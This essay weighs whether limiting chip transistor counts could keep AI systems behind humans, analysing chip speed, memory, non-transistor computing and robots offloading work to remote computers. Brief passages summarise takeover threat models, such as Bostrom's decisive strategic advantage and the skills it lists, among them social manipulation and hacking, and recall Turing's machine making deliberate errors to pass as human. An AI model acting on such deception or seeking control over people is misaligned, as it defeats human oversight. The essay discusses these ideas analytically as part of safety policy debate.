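# Limiting AI by limiting its hardware: would fewer transistors keep machines behind humans?

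## The proposal and the assumptions it rests on

Computers, robots and AI systems run on chips, which contain tiny electronic switches called transistors. More transistors have generally meant more powerful chips. Moore's law is the forecast that the number of transistors in a given area of chip would double about every two years, and according to MIT Technology Review it was one of two things that kept chips improving for fifty years. Over the same decades, machines went from adding up columns of figures to writing computer programs. If machines become more capable as their chips gain transistors, someone who worries that they will overtake people might propose reducing the number of transistors to keep people ahead.

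The proposal in this form has no known author, but three written proposals come close to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), discussed "stunting" an AI with slow hardware or little memory. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), recommended holding a machine's computing power and memory at or below human levels. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) Cogliati, in *Memory and FLOPS Hardware Limits to Prevent AGI*, looked for amounts of hardware too small to run a dangerous machine. All three limit speed and memory directly, whereas the lay proposal is meant to limit both by restricting the number of transistors.

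### Transistors, chips and models

A transistor lets current through or blocks it, depending on an electrical signal, and engineers read the two states as 1 and 0. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate. Invention & Technology's *How The Computer Got Into Your Pocket* gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Gates are enough for arithmetic. To add two binary digits, a circuit uses an AND gate to produce the digit that carries over and a small group of gates to produce the digit that stays, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A circuit can add long numbers by chaining such adders, and multiply by shifting and adding repeatedly.

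A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wiring between them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares making chips to printing. Machines project patterns of light onto a thin wafer of silicon while gases deposit material in some places and etch it away in others, and one wafer yields many chips at once. Some of a chip's transistors do calculations and others serve as memory, which holds data and programs. Most of a large machine's memory, however, is on separate chips.

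Some chips have their procedure built into the wiring, while others run software, reading the procedure from memory as a list of instructions. According to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*, a customer asked Intel for special chips for a new calculator, and the engineer Ted Hoff proposed a small general-purpose computer instead. Its processor, the Intel 4004 of 1971, was the first microprocessor on the market and had 2,300 transistors. The same chip could do a different job when given a different program.

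Engineers measure the work of AI chips in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. "Compute" means the amount of calculation a machine performs or can perform.

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for calculating with them. Training produces the weights. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, describes training as exposing a model to massive sets of text, images, sound or video so that it learns to recognise patterns. Inference is running the finished model on new material. A robot that looks at a table and works out how to pick up a cup is doing inference, with weights that another computer probably produced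 months earlier. Training takes far more computing power, but inference still needs enough memory to hold the weights. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini, which USCC lists among small language models, has 3.8 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 7.6 gigabytes, and a machine with less memory cannot hold the model in that form.

Memory must also be fast. AI processors often sit idle waiting for data, so manufacturers stack memory chips beside the processor, an arrangement known as high-bandwidth memory.

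### What "behind humans" could mean

The proposal is supposed to keep machines behind people, and "behind" has at least three meanings. In the strictest sense, a machine is behind if it does worse than people at every task.

A pocket calculator refutes that reading. In January 1971 the chip maker Mostek released the MK6010, which Trinity College Dublin's *Early calculator chips* identifies as the first "calculator-on-a-chip". According to the Old Calculator Museum, it had 2,100 transistors, which formed 360 logic gates and 160 flip-flops (circuits that each store one binary digit). The Japanese firm Busicom used the chip in its LE-120A, which Computer History Museum's *Busicom Handy LE-120A calculator* places among the first truly pocket-sized electronic calculators. The device could not recognise a face or follow a sentence, but it was better at arithmetic than nearly everyone who bought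 one.

Alan Turing had seen this point two decades earlier. He introduced his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, in a 1950 paper. There he considered the objection that a few sums would expose the machine through its "deadly accuracy". He replied, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy recount, that the machine would make mistakes on purpose. So a limit that kept machines behind people at every task would have to be below 2,100 transistors, and it would outlaw the pocket calculator, which presumably no supporter of the proposal wants.

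A more reasonable reading is that the machine may do better at some tasks but is less capable than a person across all tasks taken together. Trazzi and Yampolskiy have something like this in mind when they aim for a machine with general intelligence that is no more capable than an average person. Overall capability is hard to judge because present systems are very uneven. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the yearly international review of the science of AI safety, reports that general-purpose models can excel in complex contexts and yet fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. Whether such a system is ahead of people overall depends on how much weight one gives to mathematics and how much to everyday physical tasks. It also depends on which people it is compared with. A machine can be better at law than the average adult, but worse than a good barrister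 and far worse than the legal profession as a whole.

In the remaining sense, which concerns power, a machine is behind humans if it could not take control from people who wished to keep it, however well it scores on tests. Bostrom calls the opposite condition a decisive strategic advantage. According to an account of his argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an AI that reached superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, could gain such an advantage. It might then be impossible to constrain, so any controls would have to be in place beforehand. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for readers of Bostrom's book, lists the skills he thinks would matter most to a machine seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research,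 and making money. The list leaves out most of what people do, and Bostrom measures the skills on it against those of the other agents around.

For that reason, a machine can be behind humans in one of the two looser senses but not the other. A machine that is bad at cooking and conversation might still be very good at breaking into computers, which would make it dangerous even though it is behind people overall. A program could also surpass its owners at nearly everything intellectual but have no route to power, because it runs on one isolated computer that they can switch off. The proposal offers a single transistor limit to address two worries. People who worry that machines will do jobs better than humans need machines to stay behind overall, while people who worry about a takeover need them to stay too weak to overpower anyone.

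### Imposed limits and natural ones

Writers on AI also use "hardware limit" to mean two different things. Some limits are rules that people impose. For instance, the forum post *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested restricting chips that exceed a certain speed or are made with newer manufacturing methods. Other limits come from physics or cost. In *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Stiefel and Coggan (2020) argue that present-day semiconductor computing uses too much energy for anyone to build a superintelligence with it. An older forum post, *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for an AI's explosive self-improvement), describes a "hardware fail" in which physics stops chips from getting much better, computing power stays expensive, and nobody can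 afford the amount a self-improving AI would need for generations.

The proposal to cut transistors would impose a limit on machines rather than rely on a physical one. Legislators can set an imposed limit wherever they like, but other people can break it, evade it or vote it away. A physical limit needs no inspectors and can't be repealed, but nobody chooses where it lies, and one well above human ability gives people no advantage. Engineers also find ways around obstacles that looked physical. For example, tightly packed transistors run hot, and Tech Policy Press' *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* says chip designers eased the problem by dividing a chip into several processing cores, which spread the transistors out somewhat. An argument that nature will hold machines back, even a sound one, doesn't support the proposal, and if anything it would make the rule unnecessary.

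There is a further choice between limiting each machine and limiting all machines together. A rule of the form "no robot may contain more than so many transistors" says nothing about how many robots there may be, or about what they may do jointly. The size of the gap is easiest to see in training, where pooling hardware is normal practice. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* gives the compute of a training run as a product of four quantities:

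compute = training time × number of cores × peak FLOP/s of each × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of time that processors spend calculating. It stays below 100 per cent because they must also fetch data from memory and communicate with each other. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single processor that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s, a round figure for illustration that already allows for idle time, would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, for such a run. About 11,600 of them would finish in a hundred days. If every processor were half as fast, the developer could buy twice as many or wait another hundred days. A limit on one factor in the formula therefore restrains the product only if the other factors are also restrained.

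The number of machines might matter for running AI as well as for training it. Bostrom describes a collective form of superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects together far outperform any existing system, though no single one need be remarkable. A limit on each machine does not by itself rule this out. A compute cap, a legal ceiling on the compute used in training or on the hardware anyone may gather in one place, is closer to a limit on the total.

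### The six premises

To get from "cut the transistors" to "people stay ahead", the argument needs the following premises.

1. The transistor count of a machine's chips fixes its computing power.
2. A robot's own chips bound what the robot can do.
3. Some level of hardware keeps a machine behind people.
4. A machine at that level is still worth having.
5. Better software does not undo the limit.
6. Governments, or whoever makes the rule, can enforce it on everyone.

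Premises 1 and 2 are needed for a regulator to use transistor count as a stand-in for a robot's ability. Chips with equal counts must have roughly equal computing power, and the robot must rely only on the computing power in its body. If two chips with the same count could differ a hundredfold in speed, a manufacturer could obey the rule and still defeat its purpose. The same would happen if a robot with a modest chip could send hard problems to a large computer elsewhere.

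Premise 3 is that a safe level of hardware exists, and premise 4 is that hardware at that level would still be useful. Each condition is easy to meet alone. The calculator chip of 1971 is behind people in both of the looser senses, and a warehouse full of AI processors is certainly useful. The argument needs a single level that meets both conditions. Without premise 4, the proposal is in effect a ban on intelligent machines, which may have its own merits but is a different policy with different drawbacks.

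Premise 5 concerns time, because a rule fixes the amount of hardware on the day it takes effect, while programmers keep improving their programs. Suppose a certain chip keeps a machine safely behind people with this year's programs. For the proposal to work, the same chip must still do so with the programs of ten or thirty years from now, or someone must lower the limit as fast as the programs improve.

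Premise 6 applies the limit to everyone, including people who would rather not follow it. Staying ahead of the machines that obey the limit helps little if the machines that matter belong to a government, a company or a criminal group that ignores it. How literally to take "everyone" depends on what "behind" means. If the aim is to stop any machine from overpowering people, a single large exception could defeat it.

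The proposal needs all six assumptions to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. An advocate who was 80 per cent sure of each, and who treated them as independent, could be only about 26 per cent sure of all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.262). They are not independent, however, because several depend on where the limit is set. A lower limit makes it more likely that machines stay behind people, and leaves more room for software to improve before it does harm. But it also makes legal machines less useful, which increases the gain from building an illegal one.

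Some of the premises can also be fixed. A rule that measured speed and memory, as the three similar written proposals do, would no longer depend on how well transistor count indicates computing power. A rule that banned robots from connecting to outside computers would try to make premise 2 true by law, though the ban would also have to be enforced.

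## What a transistor count says about computing power

Premise 1 ties a chip's computing power to its transistor count. A processor's peak speed is a product of three quantities:

FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock tick × ticks per second

The clock is a regular electrical pulse that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The transistor count is not in the formula, but it limits how many arithmetic units fit on the chip. Designers decide how many of the transistors to use for arithmetic and how many to put in each unit. The product is a peak, which a chip reaches only when memory supplies numbers as fast as the units can use them.

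The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes enough figures about its P100 data-centre chip to check the formula. The chip, described in *Inside Pascal* (2016), has 15.3 billion transistors and 3,584 arithmetic units. In each tick of the chip's clock, a unit can multiply two pairs of 16-bit numbers and add both products to running totals, which makes four operations. The clock ticks 1.48 billion times a second, so the chip can perform 3,584 × 4 × 1.48 billion, or 21.2 trillion, operations per second (21.2 TFLOP/s).

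### What the transistors are for

Clock speed varies least of the quantities in the formula. NVIDIA's 2020 A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, slightly slower than the P100, and according to Asterisk, clock speeds have been flat since 2004. The large differences between chips come from how designers use the transistors.

An ordinary general-purpose processor uses very little of its energy for arithmetic. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk he gave as NVIDIA's chief scientist, Dally (2023) compared the energy of a 16-bit addition with the energy of the whole add instruction. On one ARM processor, 99.99 per cent of the energy went on everything else, such as fetching, decoding and scheduling the instruction. Dally added that chip area is proportional to energy. A processor of this kind therefore has a great many transistors for each one that does addition.

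Designers can also favour one kind of arithmetic over another. NVIDIA's K40 had 7.1 billion transistors and its successor, the M40, had 8 billion. The M40 was about a third faster on 32-bit numbers, which are typically used in graphics. Despite its extra transistors, it was eight times slower on the 64-bit numbers that many scientists need, because NVIDIA had cut the 64-bit units from 960 to 96.

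Some transistors on a chip do nothing, so two chips with the same number of transistors can differ in computing power. NVIDIA sells its H100 in two versions, both with 80 billion transistors. The full chip has 144 processing blocks, of which 132 work in one version and 114 in the other. In preliminary figures from NVIDIA (2022), the version with more working blocks reached 1,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and the other reached 800.

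The width of the numbers matters more than any of this. In long multiplication on paper, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so doubling the length of both numbers takes about four times as many small multiplications. Circuit area grows in a similar way. Dally lists the area of a 16-bit multiplier as 1,640 square micrometres and that of a 32-bit multiplier as 7,700, both for numbers with a decimal point and in the same manufacturing process. A designer who can use 16-bit numbers can therefore fit more than four multipliers in the space of one 32-bit multiplier. AI models tolerate narrow numbers unusually well, since a small rounding error in one weight among billions rarely changes the result.

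### Six chips compared

The table below covers NVIDIA's main data-centre chips from 2016 to 2026. The speeds are for 16-bit numbers and are "dense", meaning the chip does every multiplication. Manufacturers also quote "sparse" speeds, up to twice as high, for models in which many weights are zero and the chip can skip them.

| Chip | Year | Transistors (billion) | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | TFLOP/s per billion transistors | Memory speed (TB/s) |
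|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 21.2 | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 125 | 5.9 | 0.90 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 312 | 5.8 | 1.56 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 989 | 12.4 | 3.35 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 208 | about 2,500 | about 12 | 8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | 4,000 | 11.9 | 19.2 |

The H100 speed is the final figure Lockwood records, which is slightly below the preliminary one. The Blackwell speed is an estimate, half of the 5,000 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA gives for 8-bit numbers, because the H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. The Rubin speeds come from NVIDIA's published specification for its Rubin systems.

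The V100 has 1.4 times as many transistors as the P100 and is 5.9 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. OLCF's *Volta Architecture* (2018), a set of workshop slides from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, gives the same ratio in round numbers. A faster clock added only 3 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from the tensor core, a new arithmetic unit that multiplies grids of numbers, the operation AI models spend most of their time on. In one clock tick, a tensor core multiplies two four-by-four grids and adds a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 operations. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and a clock that runs at 1.53 billion ticks a second, which gives 125 TFLOP/s. According to NVIDIA (2017), the extra speed came "at only modest area and power costs".

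Tensor cores save so much energy because each instruction does far more arithmetic for the same overhead, which wastes most of an ordinary processor's energy. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction, and fetching its numbers, takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), whatever the instruction does. For an instruction that performs a single pair of 16-bit multiply-and-add steps, the useful work takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times as large. For a tensor-core instruction, the useful work takes 110 picojoules, so the overhead is only about a fifth of the total.

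The table also contains evidence for premise 1. Speed per transistor jumped twice, with the V100 and the H100, and otherwise hardly changed. From the H100 to Rubin, the transistor count rose more than fourfold, and 16-bit speed rose almost exactly in proportion. A regulator who compared only recent chips from one company, on one kind of arithmetic, could predict speed from the count quite well.

But the prediction fails when the number format changes. From Blackwell to Rubin, the transistor count and the 16-bit speed both grew by a factor of 1.6, while the 8-bit speed grew by a factor of 3.5, because NVIDIA used the additional transistors mainly for narrower number formats. Rubin reaches 35,000 TFLOP/s on dense 4-bit numbers, nearly nine times its 16-bit speed. Chips with equal counts can also differ in speed within a single generation. Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, a later version, both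 have 208 billion transistors and the same 8-bit speed, but Blackwell Ultra is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits and about twice as fast at computing exponentials, which language models use to weight earlier words.

### The sources of a thousandfold gain

Dally measured how fast a single NVIDIA chip could run AI models, and found a gain of about 1,000 times in ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. He divided it into four factors:

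| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Narrower number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | about 16 |
| Instructions that order more work at once, including those for tensor cores | about 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing processes | about 2.5 |
| Skipping weights that are zero | about 2 |

The factors multiply to 1,000. Manufacturing, the one Moore's law describes, contributed a factor of 2.5, even though the smallest features nominally shrank from 28 nanometres to 5. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an article on NVIDIA's blog, contrasts this with an earlier period, when engineers could rely on physics to make chips faster as they shrank.

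Additional transistors contributed more than a 2.5-fold gain. The K40, a close relative of the K20X, had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, eleven times as many. Tensor cores are made of transistors, and NVIDIA could not have built so many of them without the larger supply. Dally's division credits that gain to the design of the cores rather than to the transistors in them. However the gain is divided, speed rose about 1,000 times while the transistor count rose about 11 times, so each transistor in the H100 does some 90 times as much AI work as each one in its predecessor of a decade before. A manufacturer held to a fixed count could have had most of that ninetyfold gain. The gain is in operations per second, and 8-bit operations are less precise than 32-bit ones, but they are mostly sufficient for running AI models. NVIDIA claims that its 4-bit format often lowers accuracy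 by less than about 1 per cent compared with 8 bits.

Dally's figures have since grown to a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years, according to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave at the National University of Singapore. He again attributes most of the gain to something other than manufacturing. His newer list of sources includes joining several pieces of silicon in one package, which a transistor limit would cover if it applied to the whole package and not to each piece separately.

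### Processors that wait for memory

A chip can reach its peak speed only if memory supplies numbers fast enough. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules of energy, while reading one such number from main memory takes 640. Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. According to OLCF's slides, NVIDIA's V100 had six times the peak arithmetic speed of the P100 it replaced but only 1.2 times the peak memory speed, though better use of the memory gave programs 1.5 times the memory speed in practice. Over the decade in the table, 16-bit arithmetic became 189 times faster and memory 26 times faster.

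This affects language models most when they generate text. They produce it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a simple model uses all its weights once for each token. Each weight requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition. At two bytes per weight, that is one operation for every byte that arrives from memory. Rubin can do 208 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive, so a single conversation would use less than half of one per cent of its capacity for 16-bit arithmetic. Operators of large computers avoid this waste by answering hundreds of users together, so that they can use each weight for many conversations once it arrives. NVIDIA describes the text generation phase as fundamentally bound by memory.

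If a law removed nine-tenths of Rubin's arithmetic units but left its memory alone, the chip would still generate text for a single user at nearly full speed. It would be slower at training and at reading long documents, where it processes many tokens at once. But a robot that runs its own AI model serves one user, so removing arithmetic units might slow it much less than one would expect from the transistor count.

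### Exchanging hardware for time

A large cut in transistor count would slow a general-purpose processor but would not change what it can compute, given enough storage for the program and its data. A processor with few transistors can still carry out the same instructions as a large one, but it does them one after another instead of many at once.

In practice, a chip can run a model that does not fit in its memory. NVIDIA's P100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, but its address system can refer to 512 terabytes. When a program needs data stored elsewhere, the chip pauses, fetches the block that contains it, and continues. This lets programs work through data far larger than the memory, at the speed of the storage that holds the rest.

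The same calculation can take seconds or days, depending on how fast the machine can read the model's weights. A machine running a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, must read 140 gigabytes for every token. With memory as fast as Rubin's, that takes about 7 milliseconds, and an answer of 500 tokens takes under four seconds. A good solid-state drive delivers roughly 5 gigabytes a second, so each token takes 28 seconds and the answer takes almost four hours. From a hard disk at 0.2 gigabytes a second, the answer takes four days.

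The processor in the four-hour case can be tiny. It must do 140 billion operations every 28 seconds, or 5 billion per second, about one four-thousandth of what a P100 can do. At the P100's ratio of speed to transistors, a few million transistors would be enough. That is an extrapolation, and a real design would need more for control and for handling the drive, but it suggests roughly how low a limit on logic would have to be to make such a model impossible to run.

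The protection that slow hardware gives depends on the task. A robot has a fraction of a second to catch a falling cup, so a slow one will fail, but a program that looks for weaknesses in other software may have weeks. Slow hardware limits training more than running a model, because training needs many more operations. According to Asterisk, firms are unlikely to find it profitable to spend years on a single training run, so a large enough loss of speed would effectively prevent training unless the developer could buy more chips.

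### Memory as transistors

The count so far covers only processors. Main memory also contains transistors, in much larger numbers. The usual kind, DRAM, stores each binary digit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, with one transistor to let the charge in and out. A gigabyte is 8 billion binary digits, so 24 gigabytes of DRAM contain about 192 billion transistors, nearly as many as a Blackwell processor. The H100's 80 gigabytes contain 640 billion, eight times as many as its processor.

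Manufacturers do not always make clear which transistors they are counting. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that a cabinet of 72 Rubin chips contains 220 trillion transistors. The 72 processors account for only 24 trillion. The total probably also includes their 20.7 terabytes of stacked memory, which would add about 166 trillion, since the other chips in the cabinet could plausibly supply the remainder. It cannot include the ordinary memory attached to the cabinet's central processors, up to 54 terabytes, which would add another 430 trillion. The same cabinet could have 24 trillion transistors or more than 600 trillion, depending on the definition, so a law that counts transistors, as one US export rule does, has to specify which ones to include.

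A count that includes memory has a real advantage for the proposal, because it limits the size of the model that a machine can run at speed:

largest number of weights = memory transistors ÷ bits per weight

With 192 billion memory transistors and 16 bits per weight, the limit is 12 billion weights. Storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantisation, raises that limit. NVIDIA's 4-bit format makes a 16-bit model up to about 3.5 times smaller (not 4, because the format also stores scaling factors), so the same memory could hold roughly 42 billion weights. The number of bits cannot fall much further, because a weight must hold some information to be worth storing. For a given number format, limiting memory restricts fast, large models more firmly than limiting logic does.

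A limit on transistors would do little to restrict slow storage. A hard disk stores data as magnetised spots, without using transistors, and the flash memory in a solid-state drive commonly stores several bits per transistor. A machine with little DRAM could therefore keep a huge model on disk and run it, taking hours per answer, as in the example above. A limit low enough to keep language models small would also catch many ordinary computers that nobody considers dangerous, since a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory already has 128 billion transistors in its DRAM alone.

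### Computing without transistors

A rule limiting transistors would not cover machines that calculate by other means. Analogue circuits, for instance, can use a physical law to do arithmetic. The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, so a circuit can store a weight as a conductance, apply an input as a voltage, and read the product as a current. Currents add up where wires meet, so a grid of such resistors can multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step. Some researchers hope to build these grids from memristors, components whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them. According to a 2023 article in Asterisk, laboratories had made memristors of about one nanometre, smaller than any transistor in production, but the technology was still unproven.

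Light is another candidate. Asterisk reports that researchers at IBM made an optical switch 1,000 times faster than conventional transistors. The obstacle is size, because a channel for light cannot be much narrower than the light's wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres. Transistors have features only tens of nanometres across. In 2025, engineers at the American company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a processor that multiplies with light and can run standard image and language networks. Electronic chips in the same package control it and hold its data, so a transistor limit would still apply to part of the machine.

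Living cells can also do some computing. The Australian company Cortical Labs grows human neurons on a grid of electrodes. In 2022 its researchers and their colleagues reported that such a culture got better at a simplified version of the video game Pong, which is very far from anything that worries supporters of the proposal. In 2025 the company put a computer containing living neurons on sale.

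None of these methods had replaced transistor chips in large AI systems by 2026. Asterisk estimated that all non-transistor computing could bring a gain of 5 to 1,000 times, but warned that the gain might never arrive. The gap in the rule is mostly theoretical for now, but a strict limit on transistors would give companies a reason to invest in the alternatives.

### If chips stop improving by themselves

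A law may be unnecessary because transistors are approaching the smallest size that physics allows. Asterisk describes two obstacles. As transistors shrink, the energy needed to switch them falls towards the energy of random heat motion, and below a certain size they would switch by accident. One estimate puts that size at 4 to 5 nanometres for the gate, the part that controls the current, and manufacturers might reach it by 2030. The other obstacle is printing, since light cannot draw features much smaller than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's planning body for chip technology, expected printing to reach its limit around 2029. Cost became a problem earlier, because the price of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to Asterisk.

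NVIDIA's chips support part of this. The areas and transistor counts in Tirumala and Wong (2024) imply densities of about 26 million transistors per square millimetre for the V100, 66 million for the A100, 98 million for the H100 and at most 130 million for Blackwell. Each proportional increase is smaller than the last. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 mainly because NVIDIA joined two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a chip-printing machine can expose at once. If Rubin's two pieces are about 800 square millimetres each, it has around 210 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about eight times the density of the P100 ten years earlier, compared with the 32 times that doubling every two years would have produced.

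William Burns, writing for Tech Policy Press in July 2024, argued for a limit on how tightly manufacturers may pack transistors. His main concern was energy, and he wanted societies to decide how much computing they need and build no more. His proposal is close to the limit discussed here, but it restricts density, so a manufacturer could comply and still add transistors by making larger chips or more of them. It might also increase the energy used by each calculation, because denser packing has made chips more efficient. According to figures Burns cites, the number of calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years until 2009 and has doubled every 2.29 years since.

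The case that an end to transistor shrinking would stop AI is stronger than Dally's table might suggest, because the gains in that table are hard to repeat. Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 4, which leaves few bits to remove. Instruction overhead has fallen from twenty times the useful work to about 16 per cent of it in the best 8-bit case, so eliminating it would gain very little. The trend since the H100 is consistent with this. When the number format stays the same, performance has remained at about 12 TFLOP/s per billion transistors, so speed has grown only as fast as the number of transistors.

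Dally is more hopeful and, according to Merritt, expects further gains from simpler numbers, skipping more zeros, and better circuits for memory and communication. His group has built a tiny experimental chip that does 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100, with a negligible loss of accuracy on a small language model. The chip reached that figure using 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and a very low voltage, so a full-sized product would probably gain less.

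Past forecasts of a halt are a reason for caution. In Asterisk's most pessimistic case, slow memory would limit growth in training compute to about threefold by 2030, and a model worthy of the name GPT-5 would have to wait until 2040. OpenAI released a GPT-5 in August 2025. The release alone proves little, because the name doesn't measure compute, but the forecast's assumption about memory speed has also failed. The forecast assumed 30-fold growth over twenty years, and speed grew almost sixfold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin. Asterisk had warned that heat might prevent engineers from stacking more than 12 layers of memory. Rubin's stacks have 12 layers, and NVIDIA got much of the additional speed from memory with a connection twice as wide.

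If chip design stopped improving, the number of chips could still grow, and money and electricity would limit developers long before transistor size did. NVIDIA calculates that a site with 100 megawatts of power can run 40,000 Rubin chips, which together reach 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. If the chips spent 40 per cent of the time calculating, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. The largest runs had probably passed that size by 2025. Ten such sites could complete a run a hundred times larger in half a year.

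## The chips inside a robot and the computers it connects to

Premise 2, that a robot's own chips limit what it can do, fails to the extent that the robot can send work to a larger computer. How much it can send depends on how long each part of the work can wait.

To move, a robot repeatedly reads its sensors, calculates what each motor should do, and sends the commands. Engineers measure the speed of this loop in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, so a 50 Hz loop leaves 20 milliseconds (ms) for each cycle. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, divides a humanoid robot's software into layers with different deadlines. Motor control must be nearly immediate, perception and movement planning can take slightly longer, and high-level reasoning, such as planning a task or holding a conversation, can take longer still.

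Balance is urgent because a fall speeds up. In the simplest model, the robot is a stick with its weight at height h, and once it starts to tip, its lean grows as follows:

lean = starting lean × e^(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g)

Here t is time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the weight is one metre up, τ is about 0.32 seconds, so the lean more than doubles in a quarter of a second. The forces on a robot change even faster when its foot lands or its finger touches a glass.

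### What runs inside a robot

The American company Figure makes humanoid robots that do their computing on board. Figure's *Helix* describes software split into a slow model and a fast one, each on its own low-power chip. The slow model takes in camera images and a command in ordinary language, and condenses them into a list of numbers that represents the goal. The fast model combines the latest list with newer images to set the positions of the upper body's joints, so it never waits for the slow model. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third model, for balance, which the company added in 2026.

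| Model | Task | Rate | Time per cycle | Weights | Memory transistors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 0 | Balance and contact | 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | 10 million | 0.16 billion |
| System 1 | Turning images and touch into movement | 200 Hz | 5 ms | 80 million | 1.3 billion |
| System 2 | Language, scenes and goals | 7–9 Hz | 110–140 ms | 7 billion | 112 billion |

The sizes of Systems 1 and 2 and the rate of System 2 come from the first Helix. The last column assumes 16-bit weights in DRAM.

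System 0, the model that must respond fastest, is by far the smallest. If it uses each weight once per cycle, at two operations per weight, it needs 20 billion operations per second. That is about a thousandth of the speed of NVIDIA's P100, and at the P100's ratio of speed to transistors, about 14 million transistors would be enough for the arithmetic. A limit of 10 billion transistors per robot, memory included, would probably leave room for both fast models. It would exclude the slow one, which needs 28 billion transistors to store its weights even at 4 bits each.

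Brooks drew a similar lesson from insects in the 1980s, when weak computers held robots back. According to a profile in the newspaper Deccan Herald, he noticed that insects had little brainpower but were far more capable than his robots.

Current robot computers are well above such a limit. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, which went on general sale in August 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, or about a trillion memory transistors, and uses 40 to 130 watts. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 TFLOP/s for sparse calculations with 4-bit numbers. The dense figure is 1,035 TFLOP/s, about 1/34 of Rubin's, and Jetson Thor's memory is about seventy times slower than Rubin's. Even so, in tests that Maheshwari reports, Jetson Thor ran a language model with 70 billion weights at 12.6 tokens per second, while handling up to eight requests at once. The developer kit costs $3,499, according to Futurum Group's *Is NVIDIA’s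 Jetson Thor the New Brain for General Robotics?*, which lists Figure and Boston Dynamics among the early adopters.

Google DeepMind offers models for robots with a network connection and for robots without one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that turns images and instructions into movement, a planning model called ER 2, and a smaller movement model that runs on the robot itself. The smaller model's product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind), does not state the model's size, its control rate or the chip it needs, so outsiders cannot calculate which hardware limits it would fit under.

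### A delay budget

Whether a remote computer can help to control a robot depends on the total delay:

delay = network round trip + inference time

Dividing the delay by the time per cycle gives the number of cycles that pass before the answer arrives. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calculates this for π0, a model that controls robots, at 50 Hz. The remote computer has a B100, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre chips.

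| Where the model runs | Estimated delay (ms) | Full cycles that pass |
|---|---|---|
| B100, no network | 3.2 | 0 |
| B100 over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 | 0 |
| B100 in a fast cloud, wired connection | 23.4 | 1 |
| B100 over 5G | 27.8 | 1 |
| Jetson Thor inside the robot | 52.6 | 2 |
| B100 over 4G | 73.0 | 3 |
| B100 in a slow cloud, over 4G | 273.4 | 13 |

On these estimates, a robot gets an answer six times faster from a B100 over Wi-Fi than from its own computer. The network adds about 5 ms, but the larger chip cuts calculation time by 49 ms. The remote computer is faster whenever the network round trip takes less time than the larger chip saves. If a law halved the speed of the robot's own computer, its delay would rise to about 105 ms, and the B100 would be faster even over 4G. Limiting the chips inside robots therefore gives robot makers a stronger reason to use remote ones.

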